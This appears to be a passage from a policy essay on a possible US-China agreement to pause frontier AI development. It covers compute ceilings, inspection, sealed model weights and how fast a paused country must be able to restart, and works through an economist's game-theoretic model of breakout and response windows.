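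Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he announced a narrower result, saying that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how that would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a wider deal on AI safety, but Bessent mentioned no limit on training or research. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami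 in mid-December.

Xi has given some signs of wanting restraint. According to the Chinese account of their September meeting, he told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). In Shenzhen he called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

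Some evidence points the other way. The presidents discussed AI guardrails earlier in the year but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing has been courting other countries with open-source AI. Nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are public. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the advanced Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own.

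China is also behind, so it would lose less from a pause than the United States would, and a government that only wanted to slow the leader would make the same speeches as one that feared the technology. Chinese officials have similar reasons to doubt Washington. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and his administration tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Letting foreign inspectors into data centres would be much better evidence of seriousness than anything either president has said.

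### What an agreement would limit

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. They think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task) safe to build. Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

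If each chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, sixteen chips would need about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the prohibited level. A data centre with 16,000 chips could exceed the prohibited level in less than two days. It would not have a leading model by then, because that level is below what several developers were already using in 2025. But it would have broken the agreement with equipment it had been using lawfully.

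Violations may be harder to detect at an AI data centre than at a nuclear test site. An idle launch pad on Johnston Atoll served no other purpose, and an atmospheric explosion there would have been unmistakable. An AI data centre can be used to answer customers' questions one day and to train a banned model the next, and it may look much the same from outside. The provision therefore has to specify how inspectors would recognise a violation for each thing it lets a government keep.

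| 1963 safeguard | What a government could keep for AI | What would be a violation | What inspectors need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: permitted tests | Existing models in service, safety research, small training runs | Training past the ceiling, or banned research on algorithms | How chips are used, and the training history of each model |
| B: laboratories | Paid research teams, archives of code and experiments | Banned research under a permitted title | Project lists, experiment records, private interviews |
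| C: readiness to resume | Sealed weights, chips, data and training plans | Opening a seal or starting a run without notice | Seals, network equipment, rehearsals |
| D: detection | Inspectors, a chip register, intelligence services | Hiding chips or refusing access | Chip production, deliveries, power use |

### Permitted research

An AI agreement could not copy Safeguard A's call for "aggressive" testing without defeating its purpose. The 1963 treaty banned explosions only in certain places, so underground tests that improved American missiles were consistent with it. A restraint agreement is meant to delay more capable AI, which permitted research may produce.

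Finke says that a ceiling on training compute will not pause development, because better data and algorithms will keep improving the permitted models. Suppose, for illustration, that new algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ when the agreement began. That is nearly seven times the estimate that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of 2025. To keep the models from improving, the parties would have to lower the ceiling to about 3.7 × 10²² over those three years, not far above the level where monitoring starts.

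Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, describes a different approach in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Compute keeps growing, but the governments hold back algorithmic progress and require algorithmic ideas to be public.

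Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether that could work. One argued that if researchers can publish freely, somebody will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. That reader wanted to limit access to advanced work to people with security clearances, and to station Chinese researchers in American laboratories and American researchers in Chinese ones. Another thought that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, so small groups were unlikely to make such a discovery. A member of the project replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A further objection, which bears on readiness, is that if officials from both countries learned of a very efficient algorithm in each other's laboratories, both governments could run it secretly, and neither would know what the other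 was doing.

Nobody in that exchange had measurements that could settle the question. If the 90 per cent estimate is roughly right, the parties could restrict the compute that researchers use to test new training methods and leave theory and small experiments unrestricted. If it is badly wrong, chip limits will fail however strict they are, and the ability to restart will hardly matter because a violator could finish before anyone noticed.

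The safest work to permit for keeping people in practice is running existing models, looking for their faults, and studying how they reach their answers. This work still carries some risk, because methods that reduce the compute needed to run a model can also reduce the compute needed to train the next one. The parties would need a list of permitted subjects and a panel that revises it often.

Inspectors could check the training limits more easily than the research limits, as long as they count all the compute that has gone into a model. Otherwise a developer could train the model in stages, each just under the monitoring threshold. A hundred such stages would add up to the ceiling, and inspectors who counted each run separately would miss the violation.

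### Laboratories that the government does not own

In 1963 the AEC paid for Los Alamos and Livermore, so Kennedy could promise that they would keep their staff and equipment. American AI companies own their models and employ their own researchers, so a president could not honestly assure the Senate that a given company would still have its training team in five years.

The government could pay companies under contract to keep certain teams, pass a law requiring them to preserve records and equipment, or take custody of the most sensitive material, such as model weights. Contracts are the easiest option to arrange and the easiest for a company to abandon when its business changes. A law would last longer, but it could not make researchers stay if they lost interest in the work. Taking custody of the weights would make the government less dependent on the companies, though officials might not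 know how to use the weights without the people who made them.

Companies would pay for some of the readiness themselves. As long as they can sell access to existing models, they will maintain data centres and employ people who know how to run them. Specialists in very large training runs, however, would be rather like the rocket crews after 1963. Their work would stop, and companies in countries outside the agreement might hire them.

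One clear advantage of AI over nuclear weapons is that the work is easier to preserve. Engineers struggled to remake the warhead material Fogbank, but a model's weights can be copied exactly. Code and experiment logs also last if someone maintains the machines that can read them. They will not contain everything a team knows about why earlier runs failed, so staff would still need to practise. But an AI developer would probably lose readiness more slowly than a test organisation that had sent its crews home.

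Existing models could even do some of the work of restarting research. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some major companies said AI was already writing a substantial fraction of their code. A government that keeps such a model available retains some of its research capacity even as staff retire. Keeping idle staff therefore matters less, but counting staff also becomes a poor way to measure readiness. Inspectors would have to check what a laboratory's models were being used for as well as what its people were doing.

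Preparation is hardest to tell from violation in this area, because a researcher permitted to study model faults may also be thinking about a better way to train models. Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers to tell the two apart. Interviewers could compare what people say with the laboratory's record of experiments. A team that claims to be preserving old methods but keeps requesting compute for new ones would deserve a closer look.

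Companies would also have a strong interest in how the government judged readiness. Finke expects businesses with money at stake to work hard to meet any condition that would relax the limits, whether or not doing so serves the condition's purpose. They might also exaggerate their counterparts' violations, or ask for public money to maintain equipment they would have kept anyway. The AEC and the Pentagon could easily cut Safeguard C in 1969 because few people defended an idle atoll, whereas some very rich companies would defend AI readiness. The people who certify readiness should therefore have no stake in a restart.

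### Weights, chips and rehearsals

Safeguard C required "facilities and resources" for atmospheric tests. The AI equivalents would be chips, electricity, training data, code and weights. A government would have to decide separately about three groups of weights: models already in public use, finished models that a company has not released, and models still in training when the agreement begins.

Most designs can allow released models to stay in service, but unfinished models are harder to handle. If a company stops a 100-day training run after 80 days, it can finish 20 days after restarting, and a thief who copied the weights could do the same. Deleting the weights would remove both dangers if everyone did it. But nobody can prove that no copy survives, so each government would probably assume that the other had kept one. Deletion is therefore harder to verify than the dismantling of the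 US base at Eniwetok, which other countries could see was gone.

A declared copy under seal may therefore be safer than a promise to delete. Finke describes proposals in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt the others' development by withholding its key. Such a system would enforce an agreement strongly, but a government could then resume only with the consent of its counterpart, which might be the one that had broken out of the agreement. A readiness provision requires a lock that the owner can open alone but not secretly. Inspectors would watch the seal, and opening it would alert the other side. The planners of the 1960s counted their restart time from the day the president said GO, and the opening of the seal would give both governments a similar date to count from.

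The owner could prepare for training runs that it could not carry out by writing the training plan, collecting and cleaning the data, and testing the code on a few chips. It would also want an occasional full-scale rehearsal, because the forecasts for American atmospheric tests became much less reliable after the joint exercises ended in 1969.

Rehearsal is harder for AI than it was for test crews. In 1964 planners could rehearse without setting off an explosion by sending up aircraft with unloaded weapons, but an AI rehearsal is itself training. At the speed assumed above, even one hour on 16,000 chips is about 2.3 × 10²² operations, which would need approval under the Scher draft.

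The parties could avoid this problem by training on random data. The crew would start the machines, move the data, recover from failures and shut down on schedule, while the model learned nothing useful. Inspectors would need to confirm that the data were random, for example by choosing the starting number from which a computer generates them. They could then watch the operators delete the resulting model. An unannounced rehearsal, or one with real data, would be a violation.

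The Joint Chiefs asked only that the United States be able to restart promptly. An AI agreement could set a minimum restart time as well as a maximum, because a side that can resume overnight can also break out overnight. One way to impose the minimum would be to remove some of the network equipment that lets thousands of chips train one model together. Companies could usually still serve existing models, which run on much smaller groups of chips. Reinstalling the equipment would take time, and inspectors on site would see the work.

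A minimum time to resume would make each side's readiness less alarming to an honest counterpart. It would also leave a complying government slower to resume than a violator that had hidden a cluster and kept it fully connected. The longest safe minimum depends on how soon the violator's lead would become decisive, which Gan tries to calculate.

### What inspectors must see

In 1963, the three governments avoided inspections by banning only the tests they could detect from a distance. The same approach would leave AI negotiators with little to ban. Training a model puts no debris into the air, and although satellites may find a large building and its power supply, they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one.

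Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. Over time, they want to replace some visits with tamper-resistant devices on the chips, which would report what kind of work each chip was doing. To find undeclared chips, governments would combine manufacturers' records, power use, surprise inspections, intelligence and whistleblower reports. This is feasible partly because leading models need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make.

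For most of this, inspectors need to know only how many chips are present, whether the chips are training models, how much compute has gone into each model, and whether the seals are intact. They do not need to read a company's code or copy its weights. Scher and colleagues admit that verification might still leak sensitive information, and Coe and Vaynman's account of failed arms control suggests that this risk could be enough to prevent an agreement. A readiness provision adds to the difficulty, because sealed models and restart plans are among the things each side would most want to hide.

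Before any limit exists, the two governments could use the incident channel from September to announce very large training runs or ask about a suspicious one. They would first have to decide what counts as an incident. Soviet and American diplomats spent years arguing about whether "radioactive debris" included gas because nobody had defined the term beforehand, and "training" could cause similar disputes. Developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training run, and some methods have the model generate its own training material. An agreement has to specify which of these activities count towards the limit.

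### What the published designs do with capacity

Scher and colleagues, the AI Futures Project and Finke each say what should happen if an agreement ends badly. Unlike the 1963 safeguards, none of their proposals is designed to preserve the capacity to restart.

| | Scher and colleagues | AI Futures Project | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 | A fixed term, followed by conditions that a new organisation sets |
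| Main restriction | Training compute and some research | Progress in algorithms, while compute grows | Training compute |
| If the agreement fails | A state may withdraw but loses access to AI infrastructure | The parties destroy the compute built under the deal | A state may withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice |
| Capacity left afterwards | Very little, if the others can enforce this | Roughly what existed before the deal | Most of it |

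Scher and colleagues separate the right to leave from the capacity to resume more sharply than anyone did in 1963, because they think superintelligence would threaten every country, whoever built it. A state that left and restarted would create the danger the agreement exists to prevent, so the remaining parties have no interest in helping it. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and their draft provides for disrupting a dangerous project if necessary.

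This would probably work best against smaller countries. The draft puts in charge an executive council led by the United States and China. If either left, the other would have to deprive a nuclear-armed rival of its data centres, and a government might reasonably doubt that anyone would try. The two states whose breakout matters most would then keep their capacity in practice, without any rules on how to hold it. Scher and colleagues can reply that the parties would already have gathered the chips into known places, so cutting off supplies or disabling a facility would be easier than it is now. They could add that the threat might discourage leaving even if its success were uncertain.

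Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the parties keep building compute while they hold back algorithms, which creates a different problem. If the deal collapsed after ten years, they could race with far more chips than they had at the start, and a single improvement in algorithms would have a much larger effect. Destroying the chips built under the deal would return them to roughly their earlier position. The prospect of losing those valuable chips would also give both sides a reason to keep the deal.

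The rule is most likely to fail when the agreement collapses. A government that has just decided to break out has no reason to destroy its best chips, and a government that has been betrayed will want to keep its own. If only the honest side complies, the violator benefits because its rival has destroyed its own chips. Each party would need some means of destroying or disabling the other's chips, or the two would have to destroy them in small matching steps. Either arrangement would have to be in place while the parties still trusted each other.

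One commenter on the announcement liked the plan but preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let algorithms improve slowly, rather than build so much compute. The commenter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. There would then be fewer new chips to destroy. A government that left the agreement would restart with less hardware but better algorithms, which nobody can take away.

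Finke leaves the parties with most of their capacity, because the proposal assumes they cannot switch off one another's data centres and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations. During the fixed term, a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue, and the parties would then raise the compute ceiling in steps. They would have little precedent to follow, because Finke surveyed eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none sets out conditions for ending the agreement entirely.

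The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and starts building a data centre to hold them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, while the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. A signatory that gives four months' notice on the day construction starts would be free to train when the outsider's data centre opens. With a longer notice period, the outsider might be able to train first.

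That reasoning does not fit a breakout by the counterpart, whose data centres already exist. The counterpart could start training on the day it decided to cheat, and four months' notice would then protect the violator. Kennedy addressed a similar problem by saying that the United States could resume "forthwith" after a Soviet violation. The text of an AI agreement should shorten or waive the notice period when inspectors confirm a serious breach, and keep Finke's four months for other reasons to leave.

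A fixed term also lets developers spend its last months preparing to expand if they are confident that nobody will renew the agreement. Finke thinks the parties might have to widen the restrictions to cover these preparations. The Joint Chiefs' 1978 proposals for a temporary test ban raised a similar issue. A readiness provision would address it by listing the preparations allowed throughout the term. Developers would still prepare, but inspectors could measure their progress and spot a sudden increase near the end.

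Any of these designs would also have to account for the American lead. Finke assumed in July 2026 that American models were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both sides sealed their best models and kept equal restart times, the United States would restart ahead. American negotiators would find that attractive, and it might help persuade the Senate. Chinese negotiators could see it as making China's second place permanent, unless China caught up through permitted research or received something else in return. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead, which may be one reason they see no political will for it yet.

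### If restarting could be decisive

The case for Safeguard C rested on the assumption that resuming tests would be tolerable. One more atmospheric test would spread fallout and teach weapon designers something, but it would not give either superpower control over the other. Because weapon systems took years to develop, the United States would have time to recover even if it resumed testing late or because of a false alarm.

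AI may allow much less time. Scher and colleagues think that once AI systems can do AI research, they might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A single resumed training run might not be decisive, since a developer usually needs many experiments and several models to make a large advance. But neither government would know beforehand which run would start a rapid advance, and the violator might not either.

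This makes being caught unready more dangerous, which strengthens the argument for a fast restart. But it also means the restart could itself cause the disaster, since two governments racing to build something neither can control may be worse than one government doing so.

In the simple test of readiness, U was the loss from a breakout if the government is unready, and R the loss if it is ready. For nuclear tests, R was almost certainly smaller than U. Suppose that for AI the race is worse than the rival's lead, so that R is 120 and U is still 100. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the expected saving from readiness falls from 11.4 to 4.2, which is less than its cost of 5.8. Readiness would then be worth its cost only if it deterred enough breakouts to cut their probability from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent, and the events of 1961 give little reason to expect that.

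Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project restrict the capacity that the Joint Chiefs wanted to preserve, mainly because they fear superintelligence itself. The Chiefs feared what the Soviet Union would do with better weapons, and American tests were part of the answer. Being able to build superintelligence second doesn't help someone who fears the technology itself, but someone who mainly fears a Chinese or American monopoly will find the 1963 approach much more convincing. A government that signed a restraint agreement would probably have both fears, and its officials would disagree about which was greater.

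Such a government could prepare for a limited restart. Finke's plan to raise the compute ceiling in steps after the risks have fallen could also be used to respond to a violation. If inspectors found that a counterpart had trained a model with three times the permitted compute, the complying side could train one with as much compute and then stop while the two governments talked. This resembles Schelling's idea that disarmed powers could promise to match any rearmament promptly, and it would be less risky than an unlimited race.

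Matching would still be difficult. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in ability if one side has better algorithms, so the response might be too weak or too strong. The complying government would also have to know how large the secret run had been. It could learn that quickly if the violator had used a declared data centre, where inspectors record the compute. If the violator had used hidden chips, the government might have to guess, and companies eager to resume would have an incentive to overestimate the run's size.

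## Calculating how fast a paused AI programme must be able to restart

The Joint Chiefs never defined "promptly" in months. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to calculate how fast a restart would have to be for AI. In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower agree to stop improving their AI systems, but the follower secretly continues. The leader has to find out and restart before the follower catches up. Gan uses the model to test Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a long joint pause.

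### How long the follower takes to catch up

The follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, and it copies the leader, for example by training on the outputs of the leader's models or using algorithms the leader discovered. Gan calls the copying diffusion. In the simplest version of the model, own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left. There is less to copy as the follower gets closer, so the last part of the chase is the slowest. A follower that is six months behind therefore needs more than six months to reach a leader that has stopped. The catch-up time T, in months, is

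T = ln(1 + sD/a) / s

Here D is the capability gap when the leader stops, s is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research.

The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that its team developed in about a week. The team thinks the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12. These two figures are consistent only if diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress when the leader stops. With a four-month lead and the same catch-up time, the share would have to be 94 per cent.

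In the full calculation, research also speeds up as models improve and as each country adds chips. Compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that waits a year before cheating has the same gap to close but starts with twice the research speed. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months if it cheats at the start of the pause to 8.61 months if it waits 12 months and 5.74 if it waits 24, although neither country has improved its models during the wait.

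The response window is the catch-up time minus the leader's restart time. After a year's pause, a leader that needs two months to restart has 6.61 months to discover a violation that has just begun.

### Where the 6.89-month minimum comes from

To decide how long the window must be, Gan models the agreement as a game in which each country either pauses or advances. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at another 4. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks out and the other fails to respond.

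| Outcome for one country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe × value − cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A government gets 2.5 if it complies, 3.2 if it cheats unnoticed, and 1.0 if it cheats and its counterpart finds out in time and restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery within the window reaches about 32 per cent.

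Monitoring produces findings at random, averaging m a month. The chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 per cent when mw is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, inspectors need an average of only 0.032 findings a month.

The cost of monitoring sets the other limit. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and Gan assumes that monitoring costs each of them 27 times m. Neither will accept a cost greater than its gain, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

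This is a low standard of protection, because at the minimum a government that cheats anyway still has a 68 per cent chance of success. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, they would have slightly less than an even chance of catching a first-day breakout in time. This standard suits a counterpart that weighs its odds carefully, but against a reckless one, a government would want far more monitoring than Gan's two countries would pay for.

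### How restart time shortens the agreement

The main result of the calculation is the last month of a 36-month pause in which the agreement is still supportable, meaning both governments would accept the cost of the monitoring needed to deter a breakout.

| Cost of monitoring | Instant restart | One-month restart | Two-month restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
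| Double the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

At the baseline cost, each month of restart time shortens the agreement by about four months. The calculation ends at 31.8, after which the leader's scheduled restart would come before the follower could catch up.

The same numbers give the longest restart time a government can allow at each stage. The last two columns below, which are not Gan's, show the catch-up time minus the minimum window, which is 6.89 months at the baseline cost and 3.45 months at half that cost.

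| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Longest restart time at baseline cost (months) | Longest restart time at half the cost (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 24 | 5.74 | None is short enough | 2.3 |

A restart time of five months is good enough on the first day of the pause. By month 12 the leader needs to restart in less than two months, and by month 18 in about six days. The time the United States needed to resume Pacific tests grew over the years, and an AI programme whose restart time grew in the same way would be too slow within months. A fixed restart deadline would also become too slow, though later, so the agreement has to shorten the deadline on a schedule.

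Time spent deciding whether to restart also counts against the window. A 62-day delay, like Kennedy's in 1961, would have the same effect as a two-month restart time. If a government also had to give the four months' notice that Finke recommends before restarting, the agreement would stop being supportable in about the fourth month.

Other measures can prolong an agreement more than a faster restart does. Halving the cost of monitoring adds about 13 months to an agreement with instant restart, while cutting the restart time from one month to zero adds four. Gan also considers requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research, with inspections to verify it. This makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries, which lowers the minimum window to 5.44 months and extends the agreement to month 25.5. The benefit remains as long as the extra inspections raise monitoring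 costs by less than 27 per cent.

Better security also helps. If the leader could halve the rate of diffusion, then at the start of the pause the follower would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. That is a bigger gain than cutting two months from the restart time, although Gan leaves out what the security would cost.

Compute growth matters as much as any of these. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, even an agreement with instant restart would end at month 10.9. If compute stopped growing, the follower would gain nothing by waiting, and a restart time of five months would be good enough throughout. This is a strong argument for limiting chip supply during a pause, which Plan A does not do.

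### When the two countries are closer

The follower in the main example slows down as it approaches the leader because it depends heavily on copying, but a follower with more compute of its own would not slow down in this way. The table assumes instant restart and the baseline cost of monitoring.

| Situation | Shortest window at the start (months) | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
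| Diffusion supplies 41 per cent | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, with the leader's compute and no diffusion | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal rivals, six-month lead decisive | 6.0 | Never |
| Equal rivals, 12-month lead decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |

Deterring a follower that has as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Such an agreement becomes possible at half the baseline cost, but from its first day the leader would have to be able to restart in just under a month.

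If the two countries are equally capable, whichever one cheats takes the lead immediately. The useful measure is then how long a lead must be to be decisive, which nobody knows. An agreement can start only if a decisive lead is at least 6.89 months.

The leader can cheat too. In the main example, the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader, but the leader's compute also grows during the pause. If a leader's breakout is decisive after 12 months of progress at full speed, the agreement ends at month 12.4 because the follower runs out of time first. China would therefore need a restart capacity at least as much as the United States would, and a provision that protected only the leader would not sustain the agreement.

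### When the threat to restart is believable

After discovering a violation, the leader in the main example gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is believable. In Gan's breakdown, restarting wins back half of the control, and full control is worth 4. With a 60 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, that gives an expected gain of 1.2. Restarting also adds 0.6 in costs and loses the leader another 0.2 because a race is more dangerous.

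Those numbers put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40 per cent, but the risk is much higher in the scenario behind the model. The AI Futures Project's worked example gives a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development goes at full speed, and in Gan's simulation the risk reaches 80 per cent when two countries race. At 80 per cent, what the leader recovers falls from 1.2 to 0.4, less than the added cost alone, so the leader would be better off waiting even after catching the follower cheating. The follower can work this out too, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

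The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, because both countries continue safety research during the pause, which makes a later race less dangerous. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement can therefore be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. During the first six months, when the follower needs the most time to catch up, the leader's ability to restart quickly would not deter a breakout.

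The agreement still breaks down when the assumed danger is lower. If a government puts the risk from full-speed development at 25 per cent, its threat to restart is credible from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth less to it, so it has little reason to bear the cost of the pause. The agreement then lasts only until month 0.1 at the baseline cost, or month 5.3 at half that cost.

A limited restart that matched the violation might fill the early gap, though Gan considers only a full race or continued waiting. Matching would be less dangerous than a race, so the threat would be easier to believe, but it might also recover less of the lost ground. Countries could also build up safety research before the pause begins. Neither remedy depends much on how many crews or data centres are on standby.

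### When both sides are ready

In the model, the follower has no restart delay and begins its secret programme at full speed. A readiness provision that covers both countries could make that programme even faster, because it would keep the follower's researchers in practice, its data clean and its code tested.

The catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of the time lost if readiness also speeds up the follower's research, though the following calculation is not Gan's. For a small change in the follower's research speed, the loss is about the lead multiplied by the natural logarithm of the factor by which that speed rises. Suppose that the lead is six months, catching up takes 12, and readiness makes the follower's own research 18 per cent faster. The loss is then 6 × ln 1.18, or about one month. If the same provision lets the leader restart one month sooner, the response window does not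 change. An increase of about 40 per cent would cancel a two-month improvement.

Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so an 18 per cent gain in speed is equivalent to 39 per cent more compute, or nearly three months of new chips at the assumed rate of growth. Nobody has measured whether keeping a team together would help a secret programme that much, but it does not seem far-fetched if the team would otherwise have dispersed.

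The provision should therefore favour preparations that help a government restart openly more than they help it cheat. A sealed data centre with inspectors on site is of little use to a secret programme. But a government can move experienced researchers, cleaned data and tested code to a hidden location, so each side has more reason to worry about them.

A compulsory minimum restart time does not shrink the window if the follower can cheat only in declared data centres, because it delays both countries equally. If the follower has hidden chips, each extra month of minimum restart time shortens the agreement by about four months at the baseline cost.

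### How far to trust the dates

Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and calls the other national values illustrative too. Small changes in these values can greatly affect how long the agreement lasts. If the leader could expect 55 per cent of control after a race instead of 50, the follower would gain less from the pause and the agreement would end at month 10.8. A two-month restart time would shorten the agreement by the same amount.

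The model also assumes that being overtaken is a strategic defeat. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. Even if the leader stays paused for the full 36 months, it is still the first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts, in month 39.6. The leader therefore does not need to restart quickly if all that matters is reaching that level first. A fast restart is essential only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

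The model assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, doubts like those over the Chagan explosion would delay a restart, and a false alarm could start a race that neither country wanted. The pause in the example also begins when AI can automate software engineering, while Plan A would pause at about the level of top human experts, so the example's dates do not apply directly to Plan A.

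The six-month lead is easier to check. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models against American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model released in June was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. In April, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

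More recent figures vary. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models. The choice of test may explain part of the difference. According to *How far behind are open models?*, models with downloadable weights trail by eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones. All these comparisons use released models, but a secret programme would start from the best model inside a laboratory.

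If the follower continues to rely on diffusion for about 80 per cent of its progress, the catch-up time is roughly twice the lead under the simple formula. A 93-day lead would then give the leader about six months, too little for an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost even with instant restart. An eight-month lead would give it 16 months. The break-even lead is about three and a half months, uncomfortably close to the latest estimate.

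A short lead does not necessarily mean that the follower can advance quickly, though. If the AI Futures Project is right that China would need about a year even from four months behind, its developers must depend on American work more heavily than Gan assumes. American pressure on Chinese developers may provide some evidence of this dependence. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as far as nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training on another model's outputs. If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell how much of the change comes from losing chips, which slows the follower's own research, and how much from losing American models to copy.
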